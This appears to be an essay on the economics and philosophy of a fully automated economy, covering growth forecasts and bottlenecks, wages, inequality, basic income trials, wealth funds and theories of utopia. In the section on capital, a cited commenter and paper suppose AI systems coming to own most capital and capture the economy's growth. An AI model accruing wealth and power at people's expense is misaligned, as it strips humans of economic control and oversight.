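*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. In a scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, full automation takes twenty years and growth settles at 18% a year, which would double output about every four years. Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread use of AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7% over ten years, an increase that would take about five months at Korinek and Suh's growth rate.

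### The last few tasks

These high forecasts depend on machines doing nearly everything. Suppose that machines can do half of all work and only people can do the rest. Let A now stand for the amount of automated work and B for the amount of human work, and let output be

Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

When A and B are both 1, output is 1. Raising A to 2 increases output to 1.33, and raising A to 10 increases it to 1.82. If A grows without limit while B stays at 1, output only approaches 2. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses and the same number of nurses would have a similar problem.

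If machines can do B as well, the ceiling disappears. When A and B both reach 1,000, output is 1,000. Automating most of B would raise the ceiling but not remove it. If only 5% of the work still needed people, the 0.5s in the formula would become 0.95 and 0.05, and the ceiling would rise from 2 to 20. At 1%, it would be 100. A forecaster who thinks AI will do 99% of work may therefore expect a very different economy from one who thinks it will do everything.

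The formula is a special case of one that Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) use in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* to study what they call weak links. The special case assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1/2. The elasticity measures how easily one kind of work can replace another, and when it is below 1, every kind is essential. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so at an elasticity of 1/2, an infinite supply of free software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3. At that value, if AI did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity, roughly the share that office workers now do, they find that GDP would rise by less than a fifth. At an elasticity of 3/4, the same change would more than triple GDP. The result therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists have had to estimate from older machines.

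The calculation also holds the amount of human work fixed, but some of the displaced office workers would presumably retrain as nurses or electricians. If this doubled B in the simple example, output would approach 4.

The history of computing gives some support to the idea of weak links. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's latest article on AI, quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive, and the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

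Jones and Tonetti also simulate the spread of automation through production and research. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the result shows how quickly growth accelerates in the model once no bottlenecks remain.

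Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI executives to weak links. Some economists are closer to the executives. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough. Trammell and Korinek add that bottlenecks create a reason to remove them. If only people can do a job, their wages rise as everything else gets cheaper, and a robot that was once too expensive becomes worth building. This is a good argument that full automation will come eventually if it is possible, but it doesn't establish when. The tasks Jones and Tonetti expect to last for decades, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night or rewiring an old building, have little in common with the mathematics at which AI has advanced so quickly.

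### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects much less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he uses Hulten's theorem to estimate the economy-wide productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. In Fortune (2024), he put the share at 4.6% of US tasks within a decade and the saving at about 14%, for a total productivity gain of 0.66% over the ten years.

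By June 2026 Acemoglu's view had changed only slightly. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that companies would profitably automate about 5% of tasks in the near term, adding 1% or 1.5% to GDP. According to Inc. Russia, he arrives at 5% because he thinks that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to do simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of US work, and that companies will automate a quarter of those within ten years. He bases the quarter on the slow spread of older technologies. New York and London had central power stations by the early 1880s, but in the 1920s only half of factories and homes used electricity. He calls the estimate "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*.

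Acemoglu concedes that AI models have improved faster than he expected, though he still sees few applications that companies can easily adopt. If he has underestimated both AI's abilities and companies' adoption, so that AI can do 40% of work and companies automate half of that, 20% of tasks would be automated. That is four times his figure, and it might raise GDP by around 6%. The gain is still far below growth of 18% a year, because his method adds up savings on existing tasks and leaves out machines that build more machines. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used similar methods with different evidence and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points *a year*, roughly ten times his.

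However, Acemoglu isn't estimating the effects of AGI. He told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. He and Korinek therefore disagree more about how soon machines will be able to do most work, and how quickly companies will adopt them, than about economics.

### Productivity, jobs and revenue in 2026

US labor productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, had estimated growth of about 2.7% for 2025, nearly double the average of the previous ten years, and thought AI had contributed to it. He thinks new technologies pay off only after companies have spent years reorganizing around them. He also co-founded an AI consulting firm (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*). The economist Alex Imas, who keeps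 a running review of the evidence, concluded in March that AI had begun to affect the national figures. He had previously reported in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that he found no sign of this.

Luck is skeptical in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder, and it rose by only 0.07% in the same year. Unlike this measure, labor productivity also rises when companies buy more equipment per worker, which they have done on a vast scale by building data centers. Still, if AI were already making the economy much more efficient, the San Francisco measure should have risen more.

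Low use may explain part of this. A study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and colleagues found that executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, according to The Nightly's February article *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labor productivity.

The effects on jobs are also uneven. In August, researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no widespread displacement, but the employment gap among young workers that they link to AI had widened to 19%. Watson's *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen* cites a review of 74 studies whose estimates of AI's effect on employment range from a fall of 20% to a rise of 25%. Despite his modest forecast for output, Acemoglu thinks unemployment could triple within ten years if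 governments do nothing. His two views are compatible because a machine only slightly cheaper than a worker can take the worker's job while adding very little to output.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue passed $100 billion in July. That is about a third of 1% of US GDP, and it is revenue, not profit. The share of income going to owners across US private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, by Jones and Tonetti's figures, so most of the rise came before companies had much generative AI to use.

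### Land, energy and the best seats

Full automation would not produce more land. Owners of natural resources now receive less than 5% of income, so land and minerals don't limit production much. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if this share stayed at 5%, automation could still raise the growth rate more than tenfold, but growth would not keep accelerating. If land became essential and nothing could replace it, output would eventually stop growing and landowners would receive almost all income.

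Energy sets a clearer limit. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. If energy use grew 2% a year, it would match that sunlight in 430 years, or in about three centuries at 3%. But nobody could cover the whole planet with perfect solar panels. Panels that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity and covered 1% of the planet, an area larger than the European Union, would supply about ten times today's energy use.

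| Growth in energy use per year | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow 5,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 116 | 430 |
| 18% | 14 | 51 |
| 30% | 9 | 32 |

At ordinary growth rates, the world would not reach these limits for many generations, but at the rates Aschenbrenner expects, it would reach both within the lifetime of a child born when the boom began. Nuclear power or solar panels in space could postpone the limits, and output can grow faster than energy use if people use energy more efficiently. But unless explosive growth needed hardly any more energy, it could last for decades at most on Earth, which would still be long enough to make everyone very rich by present standards.

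Some things would stay scarce even with unlimited energy. AI could produce a million good films a year, but people would still have only 24 hours in a day to watch them. AI also couldn't manufacture the attention of a particular person, such as a mother or a friend.

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch described another kind of scarcity, that of *positional* goods, whose value depends on other people not having them. A place at an elite university is worth less if everyone has one, and a quiet beach stops being quiet when everyone can afford to go there. Economic growth can't give more people a house in the best part of town. Altman's robots could build almost anyone a copy of a beach house, but they couldn't supply the beach. The Korean newspaper *Kyunghyang Shinmun* quotes a prediction from the technology industry that the only scarcity left will be what people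 create deliberately, or things like unique works of art. Hirsch's examples suggest that more goods would stay scarce than this prediction implies.

Abundance is therefore most plausible for food, clothing, medicine and ordinary housing on cheap land. Access to positional goods depends on how much money a person has compared with everyone else.

### What happens to wages

In the bottleneck example, the share of income that goes to human work rises as A grows, if each kind of work earns what it adds to output. That share is half when A and B are both 1, reaches 91% when A is 10, and approaches 100% as A grows further. Machines do more and more, but they become so plentiful that adding another is worth almost nothing, while people's work stays scarce. Something similar has happened with computers, which are everywhere even though business spending on them is only about 4% of GDP. AI Frontiers'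 *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues on these grounds that workers could do well from AI.

Radiologists so far fit this pattern. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that radiologists do much more than read scans, so automating 75% of a job can raise the pay for the remaining tasks. But if AI can do the whole job, as self-driving cars may for Uber drivers, the wage falls.

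Once machines can do every job, human labor no longer limits output, and labor's share of income shrinks. Total wages equal output multiplied by that share, so they can still rise if output grows enough. Suppose output is 100 and workers receive 60. If automation raises output to 2,000, workers receive 100 with a 5% share but only 40 with a 2% share.

Trammell and Korinek don't know whether wages would rise, stagnate or fall. If robots are only close substitutes for people, wages can rise rapidly because people complement the robots a little and robots are abundant. If robots are perfect substitutes, wages stagnate. They can fall if investors buy robots instead of tools for workers, and the outlook is also worse if people and robots need the same scarce land. Korinek guesses that people may continue to find work in childcare, sports, the arts and religion, where customers want a human being.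 In Korinek and Suh's scenario, though, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete.

Goods would be most abundant if no jobs needed people, because growth could then be explosive. But most people would lose their main way of paying for those goods, and income would go mainly to whoever owns the machines. If a few jobs still needed people, growth would be slower, but workers would have something valuable to sell.

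### Capital in the 22nd century

Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Many economists replied that he was wrong about the past, since extra machines raised wages and lowered the returns to their owners. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, agree with these economists about the past but think AI will make Piketty right about the future. If capital can produce goods without labor, owners can keep accumulating it without raising wages or lowering their own returns. Almost everything would eventually belong to the people who started out richest when the change came, saved the most and invested the best, or to their heirs.

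Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. The US figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If all income came from wealth and every kind of wealth were equally productive, the US income figure would rise to 0.75. Income could be even more unequal than that, because poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would contribute nothing to an automated economy. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded stock that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Ordinary investors can't invest in many of the fastest-growing companies.

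Poor countries could also lose their best route out of poverty. For about 75 years they have tended to grow faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers much more productive. If work becomes worthless, a country with many people and little capital has no basis for growth. Amodei's dream of 20% growth in the developing world would then depend on something else, such as enormous foreign investment or gifts.

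Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that labor's share of income reaches zero only in extreme cases. Either robots must be perfect substitutes for people, so that no one has an advantage at any task, or capital must accumulate forever without its returns falling too low. Fast progress makes the second case harder to sustain, because last year's chips lose value when better ones arrive and investors must earn enough to replace them. Albrecht accepts that capital's share might rise to 60% or 70%, but expects it to settle below 100%.

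This is a fair criticism of the most dramatic claim, but a society could have a serious problem without reaching that extreme. If owners of capital received 70% of income and ownership stayed as concentrated as it is now, most families would depend on the remaining 30%. They might still be better off than today if output had grown enough. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that wages could be very high in absolute terms, which is what matters for buying food or medicine. A family with a tenth of its present share of an economy a hundred times larger would be ten times richer. It would still be outbid for a house near the sea, and a family with neither work nor capital would receive no share of the income.

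The argument also assumes that people will keep owning the capital. A commenter on the essay who helped write the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* expects AI systems to end up owning it instead, because they will understand new kinds of investment better than people do. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar scenario, in which AI captures a growing share of the economy and all the extra growth. If that happened, even today's billionaires would lose out.

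### Would governments still need their citizens?

*Gradual Disempowerment*, published in 2025 by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, is about power more than income. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. Workers can strike, taxpayers can protest, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does the work, produces the tax revenue and staffs the army, a government can neglect its citizens without losing much. This could happen without any AI rebelling, as each employer or ministry replaced people because AI was cheaper or better, until people had little left to bargain with.

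Oil states offer a partial comparison. A government funded by oil depends less on taxing its people, and many such governments are undemocratic. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them. The example is less reassuring than it looks, because Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, offices and army.

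Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation, and they expect redistribution to become easier in one respect, because high taxes would no longer discourage hard work. They suggest that ordinary people might keep some power through their ability to do damage, just as people who no longer do physical work stay fit by going to the gym. The commenter from *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a government would have a reason to want fewer people if large populations were dangerous.

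The commenter has the stronger argument, since few people would want to live in a democracy that depended on threats of mass murder. A more hopeful answer is that the change will be gradual. Acemoglu warned Lichtenberg that there have been revolutions wherever 30% or 40% of new graduates couldn't find jobs. Even if that hasn't always been true, governments will have strong reasons to fear unemployed voters for as long as police officers and soldiers are human. People who want a guaranteed share of the proceeds would be wise to secure it during that period.

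### A thousand dollars a month

Direct cash payments are the simplest way to give people such a share, and Altman helped pay for the largest American test of them. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through OpenResearch, a nonprofit Altman founded, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports results, revised in September 2025, from a study of 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois with household incomes of no more than three times the federal poverty level. A randomly chosen 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. Households had earned about $29,900 on average in 2019, so the larger payment raised their income by about 40%.

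Recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely than the control group to be in the labor market, and they worked one to two hours less a week. Their own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. For each dollar a household received, it earned about 29 cents less, partly because recipients' partners also cut their hours. Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure and didn't find better jobs. Their reported well-being improved in the first year, then returned to the control group's level.

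The averages leave out some of what the money did. CBPP's *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* stresses that recipients in their twenties spent much of the time they gained on education, and that the study detected no effect on employment among those aged 30 to 40. The 19th (2024) reported that one mother told the researchers the money let her leave her job after her child's autism diagnosis. However, the average drop in income of about $1,800 a year combines surveys with state earnings records. The records alone show a larger loss, which Pathways to Work, a US government review of the evidence, puts at $1,141 in the eleventh quarter.

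The payments also began during the pandemic, when many people were out of work. Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here's How People Spend It* explains that both groups worked more as the economy recovered, but recipients' work rose by less. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) reviews 122 American programs. Among these, the 30 randomized trials with published employment results found an average rise in employment of 0.8 percentage points. The four largest found an average fall of 3.2 points, close to the OpenResearch result, and they deserve more weight because most of the others were small and lost many participants.

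These trials are useful evidence about the next decade or so, while the economy still needs most people to work. Most recipients of $1,000 a month kept their jobs, and the reduction in work was moderate. After full automation, the same reduction wouldn't matter because robots would do the work. A three-year program for 1,000 people, funded by donors and grants, also can't show whether a government would keep paying 250 million people who had lost the power to strike.

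### Who would own the machines?

A public wealth fund would give citizens an income from capital they own. The government would buy or receive shares in companies and pay out the returns, much as Alaska pays its residents from a fund built on oil money. Alaska's payment was $1,606 in 2019. Paying $1,000 a month to 250 million American adults would cost $3 trillion a year. At a 5% return, that would take a $60 trillion fund, more than Altman's 2021 estimate for the value of all US companies. If full automation raised returns to 20%, $15 trillion would be enough. A fund on this scale is implausible today but might become affordable in the world that Altman promises, if the government acquired its shares before the boom raised their price.

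A fund can also hold shares in foreign companies, so it would keep earning if robot factories moved abroad. Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital, preferably with especially high rates on large inheritances, and they think it will have to be global because capital could leave any one country that taxed it. Today investors can move capital only slowly to avoid a country's taxes, since most of it is already in place and new investment is small by comparison. If capital doubled every year, most of it could be somewhere else within a year or two, and robot factories wouldn't need to stay near skilled workers. A tax on land would avoid this problem because land can't be moved, but it can't raise more than landowners receive. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5% of world income, with somewhat more available from valuable city land.

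Albrecht warns that taxing capital heavily too early would hurt workers, because while labor still matters, less investment means fewer tools for each worker and lower wages. Trammell and Patel admit that their tax would also slow growth, perhaps by more than capital taxes do now. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, likewise favor a tax-funded basic income if capital comes to receive all income. A tax that makes sense after full automation could do harm before it, but by the time everyone agrees that it is needed, the owners of capital may be too powerful to tax.

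International agreement looks even harder. A country that refused to join could attract so much capital that it soon outgrew the countries trying to punish it. The money from a fund or tax in the United States would also go to Americans. People in Malawi, which has no large AI companies to tax and little capital to put in a fund, would have to rely on the generosity of foreign voters.

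## Would a world of abundance be good, and can anyone describe it?

Even if the machines work and people everywhere, including in Malawi, get a generous share of what they produce, the result might not be worth wanting, so Wright tests desirability separately. Nearly everyone wants less cancer and cheaper food, but beyond that, people's hopes for utopia are often incompatible. A devout Catholic and a libertine can't both have their ideal society if everybody has to live in the same one, however cheap energy becomes.

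### A utopia made of utopias

The philosopher Robert Nozick began the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with this disagreement. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, Gandhi, Ayn Rand, the Buddha and the reader's own parents, among others, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them, and whether their ideal society would be urban or rural, luxurious or austere, safe or dangerous. Nozick finds it incredible that one answer would suit everyone, and even more incredible that we already know enough to describe it.

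He proposes a framework in which people may found any community they like and join any that will accept them, but may not force anyone else to join. The communities don't have to be liberal. A commune can refuse to let members keep private property, and a religious town can restrict which books circulate. People try communities out and leave the ones they dislike, so some empty while others grow and get copied.

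Nozick calls this process a *filter device*. The alternative, a *design device*, is to work out the best society and then build it. A filter requires less knowledge, because people can notice that a way of life doesn't suit them without being able to say what would. He asks readers to imagine cavemen designing the best possible society for all time, and then to consider whether the reasons we smile at the cavemen also apply to us. This part of the argument works even if a single best society exists, since people would still have to find it.

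Material abundance might make the framework more practical. Today a group of poor people can't easily buy land and build a town, and leaving a community can mean losing a job and a home. Cheap construction and a guaranteed income would help with both, though land would still be scarce.

### Who guards the framework?

Someone has to stop communities from invading one another and make sure that people can leave. Nozick accepts that this may take a central authority, but says he has nothing special to add to the literature on how to control one. He also admits that the right to leave gets complicated. A community may have paid for a member's education on the condition that he use his skills there. Parents may not want their children to know about a sexually free community a hundred miles away. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children*, a post on a libertarian blog, adds that parents in isolated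 communities may mistreat their children. A child who has never heard of the outside world can't make much use of a right to leave. If the authority inspects schools to prevent this, it imposes a view of how to raise children.

Nozick says his framework is equivalent to the minimal state, which only protects people's rights. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas disputes this in *E pluribus plurum* (2012). He thinks Nozick's utopia is "achievable outside the state but not within it". *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* quotes this passage and rejects it. But even people who aren't anarchists can see the difficulty with Nozick's claim, because people could leave any community within the framework but not the authority that guards it.

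The framework isn't neutral between utopians either. Nozick distinguishes *existential* utopians, who want their kind of community to exist for those who choose it, from *missionary* utopians, who hope to persuade everyone, and *imperialistic* ones, who are willing to use force. The framework rules out only the imperialistic ones, but Nozick wanted to defend it without relying on his moral arguments for liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* suggests a non-moral reason on his behalf: people know so little about the best society that sensible utopians should prefer voluntary experiments to coercion. That reason won't persuade a utopian who is certain of being right. It seems better to admit that the framework favors individual choice and to defend that openly.

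Nozick also assumes that communities can mostly leave each other alone. That is reasonable for a kibbutz and a monastery, but it would be a poor assumption for a community building a superintelligence.

### What would people do all day?

Having many communities to choose from would matter less if none of them offered anything worth doing. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) addresses this problem by distinguishing two ways in which machines could make people redundant. In *shallow* redundancy, machines do all the paid jobs, but people still have reasons to cook, learn languages, exercise and raise children. In *deep* redundancy, people lose those reasons too. They could still go to the gym, for example, but a drug would keep them fit without it. A change to the brain could teach them French without lessons, and a robot could be a more patient parent than they are. Deep redundancy would require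 technology far beyond AGI as most definitions describe it.

Bostrom offers several sources of value that could survive even this. People could feel intense pleasure and have rich experiences, such as appreciating great beauty. They could do things for their own sake, or give themselves artificial purposes by adopting goals they can reach only through their own efforts. They could also find purposes in their culture and their ties to other people. If a friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a robot with a better voice is no substitute, because she wants you to do it. Keeping a promise or honoring a dead grandparent may work the same way.

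The wedding is the most convincing of these cases, because nobody has to pretend that the task is necessary. The purpose is real as long as the friend wants it. But some people have more access to this kind of purpose than others, and a lonely person might find very little of it.

The philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a world without necessary work in *The Grasshopper* (1978) and concluded that people would play games. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but accepts the rule against doing so because without it there would be no golf. In Suits's utopia, machines supply any house on request and hold the answers to all scientific questions. Anyone who still wants to build a house or discover a truth has to ignore the machines, like someone solving a crossword without looking at the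 answers, so carpentry and science become games too. Suits was somewhat uneasy about this conclusion. Near the end, the title character has a vision in which people decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games.

John Danaher, an Irish legal scholar and philosopher, is more cheerful. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work makes most people miserable, so society should hasten the end of work and let people spend their time on games and in virtual worlds. He defends a "retreat from reality" and holds that much of what people call real is already virtual. In an article for the IEET, the institute that James Hughes runs, Danaher draws on Suits and the philosopher Thomas Hurka to argue that a life of games allows a kind of flourishing. Hurka thinks that achieving something difficult has value even when the goal itself has none, as in chess.

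Virtual worlds would also suit Nozick's framework. They need hardly any land, and residents could move between them in seconds. But whoever ran the computers would have far more power over the residents than any authority Nozick had in mind.

### What games don't replace

Gregory Conti, a political theorist at Princeton, doubts that people could flourish in such a future. *The End of Vocation* (Conti, 2026) argues that each problem AI solves leaves one fewer area in which people can excel through hard work and intellect. He foresees "more science but fewer, or no, scientists". This objection applies even if the people building AI deliver everything they promise. Conti opens with a speech in which Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said that communism doesn't sound good even in theory because it imagines a world without heroes or great causes. Conti thinks this criticism fits the people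 building AI even better.

Chess supports Suits and Danaher, since people play it as enthusiastically as ever even though computers have been beating world champions since 1997. But chess was always a game. A mathematician who had spent years on the Navier–Stokes problem presumably wanted both to know the answer and to be the one who found it. OpenAI's agents gave her the answer, but she can no longer be the one who found it. She could try to prove the result without looking at their proof, but nobody would be waiting for it. Conti is right that this is a loss, and games don't fully make up for it.

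But it isn't a good reason to give up the benefits. An oncologist may find her purpose in treating cancer, but she wouldn't want people to keep getting cancer to preserve that purpose. Few people have such a vocation anyway. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic observes that people who save lives for a living don't seem noticeably happier than others. Conti could reply that a meaningful life need not be happier.

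There isn't much evidence about how people would cope with abundance. In the OpenResearch cash trial, recipients' well-being rose early on but the gain soon faded, which suggests that a little more free time doesn't transform people's lives. The trial is weaker evidence about a world in which nobody works, because most recipients kept their jobs, as did most people around them.

### Why utopias sound unpleasant

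In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky reports that he collected descriptions of utopia, wrote more of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate them. None reached an average of 4 out of 5. He thinks utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they leave out conflict, and people enjoy overcoming difficulties and often make friends that way. They sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of living, and readers then imagine everyone having to live like that. They sound alien because readers miss things about their own lives that they might never have thought to list.

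One of his examples is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Its characters work about four hours a day, eat well and have plenty of time for music and tennis. Each detail seems better than what most people have, yet Karnofsky pictures fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. His unease grows when he learns that the community frowns on saying thank you. He finds the place uncomfortably close to *Brave New World*, the 1932 dystopia by Julian Huxley's brother Aldous.

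Respondents liked individual features much better than whole societies. "No one goes hungry", the absence of violent conflict, and the absence of racial and gender discrimination all averaged at least 4.5. The most popular full description resembled Nozick's utopia and emphasized freedom, even though most respondents were on the political left. It also described everyone as happy and having strong friendships, which may have raised its score as much as the freedom did. But Karnofsky points out that people can't picture such abstract visions.

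In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky tries to get around this by describing a range of worlds. One end of the range is today's world without cancer, which is hard to object to but not very inspiring. At the other end, everyone constantly feels the greatest possible pleasure, which many people would call a dystopia. In between, nobody has to work for food or medicine, and people make elaborate art and games but still fail and envy one another. Karnofsky then imagines a waiting room with a door to each world and a way back. He finds this more satisfying than any of the individual worlds.

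Karnofsky's explanation is a good reason not to treat an unattractive description of a world as evidence against that world. A medieval villager would probably have hated an accurate account of modern life. But someone whose utopia really was horrible could give the same explanation, so it can't show that a wonderful future is possible. Karnofsky is fairly candid about this and calls his own confidence a "faith in the unseen".

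The survey also suggests that people who support one promise don't necessarily support another. They agree on ending hunger but not on what society should look like afterwards. An executive can't win support for a posthuman future by pointing out that everybody wants a cure for cancer.

### How a pleasant future could fall far short

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, thinks that even if people agreed on a pleasant future, they might be aiming much too low. He and Fin Moorhouse argue this in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). They use the word "eutopia", literally "good place", because a very good future needn't be perfect.

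Moorhouse and MacAskill ask readers to consider a *common-sense utopia* in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. They think even a world that sounds this close to ideal could contain a moral catastrophe that its inhabitants would not notice. For most of recorded history, people lived with slavery or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't see clearly that these were wrong.

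An abundant future could go wrong in new ways. If people own conscious digital minds as they now own software, and those minds matter morally, the owners may be doing an enormous wrong. But if digital minds get the vote and multiply quickly, they could soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values. Theories of well-being would also disagree more about which outcomes are good. Today, money and health help people whether well-being consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or goods such as friendship and knowledge. But an advanced civilization could fill the world with machines that feel bliss and do nothing else, which would be superb if only pleasure matters and nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge are essential.

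Moorhouse and MacAskill define a future's value using gambles, with extinction worth 0 and the "best feasible" future worth 1. The best feasible future is one that goes better than 99.99% of possible futures. A future is worth less than 0.5 if an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction would be better than that future for certain. They call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

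### Multiplying instead of adding

To show how one failure could spoil the whole, they suggest that the value of the future may be a *product* of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity. They give an example with six factors, scored from 0 to 1:

0.94 × 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.89 × 0.99 × 0.87 ≈ 0.021

The scores average 0.78, but their product is close to zero because one of them is very low. The paper compares this to a person whose life is going well except for severe depression.

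Their toy model has five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expected product is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.99th percentile scores about 0.64, so a mostly great future has to score above 0.32. How many do so depends heavily on the assumptions:

| How the five factors combine | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|
| Averaged, each varying independently | 62% |
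| Multiplied, each varying independently | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, all rising and falling together | 13% |

(The threshold is half the value of the 99.99th-percentile future in each row.)

The pessimistic result therefore depends on multiplying the factors and treating them as independent. Multiplying is reasonable for some factors, since freedom is worth little to people in agony. It is less obviously right for diversity, because a world of very similar happy people might lose some value without losing nearly all of it. Independence is also doubtful, because a society that thought carefully about the rights of digital minds would probably think more carefully about other moral questions too. Even so, 13% is much lower than people would expect if they assumed that abundance and freedom would be enough.

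Moorhouse and MacAskill separately argue that if twice as many flourishing lives are always twice as good, a civilization that filled the Milky Way and then stopped would achieve about one twenty-billionth of what was possible, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. They also argue that most limits on how much value more lives can add, though intuitive to many people, don't make a mostly great future easier to reach. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably so small a part of the total that doubling it still roughly doubles the difference humanity makes. If good and bad things have separate limits, a single solar system's worth of misery could stop a flawless civilization of 10²² stars from being mostly great. The only view they find that makes a mostly great future easy to reach subtracts the bad from the good before applying a low limit.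 Strangely, that view implies that when the two totals are huge and almost equal, adding one happy solar system can turn a future no better than extinction into a eutopia.

They conclude from this that nearly every plausible moral view is *fussy*, meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. But they consider only views that can rank every possible future and give each one a number, and they concede that some reasonable views can't. Nozick allows that very different lives may tie as the best for a person. Someone who thought the same about societies might consider a thriving village and a thriving galaxy impossible to compare, and so couldn't begin the calculation about galaxies.

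Readers may also assume that a low score means a barren or hollow future. One participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* says that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could be our own world with all the harm and pain removed, which most people would be delighted to have.

MacAskill uses these ideas to decide what to work on. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and its future will be 10% as good as possible if it does. Making survival certain would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible, if humanity survives, would add 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%. The second improvement is 36 times as large, though MacAskill admits that it may be much harder to achieve. People could still reach such a future by aiming for it, just as engineers build airplanes even though hardly any arrangement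 of metal can fly. But it is harder to aim for the best future when nobody can say what it looks like.

### Viatopia, or a place on the way

MacAskill proposes aiming first for *viatopia*. His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research nonprofit Forethought, defines this as a stage at which a society is heading for something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. He compares it to the position of a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but can still see the point of a good education.

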